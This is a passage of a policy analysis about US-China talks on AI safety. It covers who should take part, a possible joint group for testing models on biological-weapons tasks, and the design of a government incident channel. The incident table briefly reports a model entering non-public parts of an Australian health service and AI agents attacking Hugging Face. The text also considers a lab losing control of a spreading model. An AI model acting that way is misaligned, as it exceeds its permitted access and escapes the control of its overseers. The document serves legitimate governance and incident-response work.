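Who needs to take part depends on what the talks are meant to achieve. An exchange of testing methods needs the Commerce Department and the labs, while a promise to withhold dangerous models from the market would probably need Congress as well.

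Some legislators are possible allies. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure crisis channel with China, modeled on the Cold War hotline to Moscow. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that her plan also includes enforceable safety standards and independent testing. The president can open a channel without her permission, but Congress pays for the staff. Briefing her early would also give the channel a defender if senators who distrust Beijing attacked it.

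China's Cyberspace Administration enforces the rules on AI models and can also influence the leaders who approve a deal. Asia Society expects the agency's warnings about AI to reach top leaders quickly because Cai Qi oversees the cyberspace system. An American team that met only Chinese diplomats could therefore win their agreement without anyone making the case to Xi.

Either government may also want talks that achieve nothing. Kimmel lists several motives for both Washington and Beijing, including a need for good news at a tense summit, a wish to look responsible and a hope of stalling binding rules. A stakeholder map cannot prevent this, but a small first task with a deadline, such as exchanging lists of testing staff by the end of January, would expose it sooner. A government that wanted only the announcement would miss the deadline. The SI Dialogue has set no such public task beyond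 holding its next exchange.

### An example: testing models for help with biological weapons

Suppose the two governments want to agree on a list of dangerous biological tasks for which developers must test their models, and on how to report the results. The table lists a proposed participant for each function. These assignments are inferences from each body's work, and neither government has announced such a group.

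| Seat | Likely agency and adviser | Its interest | What it should withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chair | State Department's arms control bureau; a Treasury aide as link to Bessent | A lasting role in AI; a text that fits existing treaties | Intelligence on suspected weapons programmes |
| American tester | CAISI; specialists from Anthropic and OpenAI | Proof that its tests are useful; a more secure position in government | Test questions, answers and prompts that defeat safeguards |
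| American weapons expert | Energy Department's nuclear security agency; biologists from the national laboratories | Keeping weapons knowledge from spreading | Classified test results |
| Chinese chair | Foreign Ministry's arms control department; Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Equal standing; careful wording | Other agencies' confidential positions |
| Chinese regulator | Cyberspace Administration; Shanghai AI Lab | Better tests, and control over what companies disclose | Ways round the safeguards of Chinese models |
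| Chinese biology expert | Science ministry; scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Preventing outbreaks; avoiding a new quarrel over Covid-19 | Security details of biological laboratories |

The Energy Department is a poor fit for talks about pathogens because its experience of testing models concerns nuclear and radiological dangers. Its biologists would have to adapt that experience. Asia Society does not discuss a health ministry on either side, although health officials would know best which steps in making a pathogen are hard. An organiser using its list would probably want to add a health ministry from each country.

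The Americans also test some models in classified settings, while Asia Society finds that Chinese technical institutions don't appear to have comparable arrangements, so the group would have to work with unclassified material. It could start from version 2.0 of China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers biological misuse and includes a system for grading risks. Shanghai AI Lab has also published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the Entity List, could advise from outside the group.

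The hardest task is to tell a demanding test from an easy one while both sides keep their questions secret. Each side could run its private test on the same open-weight model, and the two could then compare only the grades. If CAISI rated the model dangerous and Shanghai AI Lab rated it harmless, they would know that their tests differed and could discuss why in general terms. Nobody would need access to Claude or GPT. The method cannot show which test is better, though, and criminals could learn from a published result which model to download.

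The order of the work follows from the consents it needs:

1. In the end, the Cyberspace Administration must put the list into the tests it requires, and American labs must accept it in their agreements with CAISI.
2. Before that, Bessent and He must approve the text, with no objection from Trump or Xi.
3. Before they see it, the testers must have tried it on real models.
4. Before the testers meet, the labs and security agencies must agree on what nobody may disclose.

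The first conversation on the American side is therefore in Washington, among Bessent's staff, the Commerce Department and the labs. Commerce controls whether CAISI takes part, and the labs can block the result while testing remains voluntary. On the Chinese side, the Cyberspace Administration, under Cai Qi, can block the result, although Xi could stop the work at any point. Even with an excellent text, the chairs can fail if Commerce or the Cyberspace Administration first reads it at the signing.

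### The incident channel: who calls, who answers and about what

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of the incident channel, which are almost identical apart from "SI" in one and "AI" in the other. Besides the missing definition and staff, EconoTimes found no public account of what either side should do after an alert.

Earlier channels between the US and China failed for reasons that whoever designs the AI talks can partly address. The two countries agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008, according to War on the Rocks, a website on security policy. Elmgren and Koh report that a call on the defence link needs 48 hours' notice, and that China did not answer calls after NATO bombed its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or after a mid-air collision in 2001. After a call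 about the Chinese balloon went unanswered, Fortune (2023) pointed to slow collective decision-making and to Chinese leaders' suspicion that Americans use hotlines to escape the consequences of a provocation.

A written message avoids some of this because the duty officer can acknowledge it without expressing an opinion, and superiors can discuss a reply. IAPS recommends a standard text template for serious incidents. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes a working model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Washington and Moscow created in 1987 and which still operates around the clock. The State Department hosts the American end.

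Elmgren and Koh would have the State Department run the AI channel with CAISI's help, with the Chinese Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration as their counterparts. An American lab that lost control of a model would tell CAISI, whose experts would help the State Department write the alert. A Foreign Ministry officer would receive it and pass it to the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator, which could warn Chinese companies. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the Cyberspace Administration lead, which would save a step. The Foreign Ministry is more used to dealing with Americans, but the regulator's duty officer should probably receive a copy of the alert at the same time.

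They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude gradual problems, as well as attacks that one government clearly attributes to the other.

| Event | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service | Probably not; OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patients' records |
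| In July 2026 agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | Arguable; yes if they had begun to spread abroad |
| Criminals steal an advanced model and copies spread | Yes, if it can do serious harm |
| American military drones lose contact with their controllers in the South China Sea | Yes by the wording, but a civilian channel would be the wrong place |

The drone case is close to one in Lawfare, which also describes a hypothetical call from China about a dangerous model from a third country. Godek and Elmgren would send reports of military accidents through existing defence channels. China has ignored those channels, so the civilian desk might at least forward a copy.

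Nobody may know at first whether an event is an accident. A rule that excluded attacks would tempt officials to wait for proof of who was responsible. It would be better to send a short first message identifying the system involved, describing what it is doing and stating whether the sender intended it, then classify the event later. Both governments would have to authorise their duty officers in advance to send this message, because a Chinese officer who had to ask Cai Qi's office first could lose hours.

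Labs must also tell their governments in time. New York's RAISE Act gives them about 72 hours to report, and California and China also have reporting rules, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Three days is soon enough for a review but far too long when an agent is spreading between networks. Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a threshold works only if somebody at each stage has the data to see that an event has crossed it. For instance, a lab that can see only its own computers cannot apply a rule based on the total number infected.

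Elmgren and Koh want the two desks to exchange information regularly outside emergencies. Routine messages would give the officers practice and make a later alert seem less like an accusation. A weekly test message would be an easy way to start, and each government would soon learn whether the other was answering.
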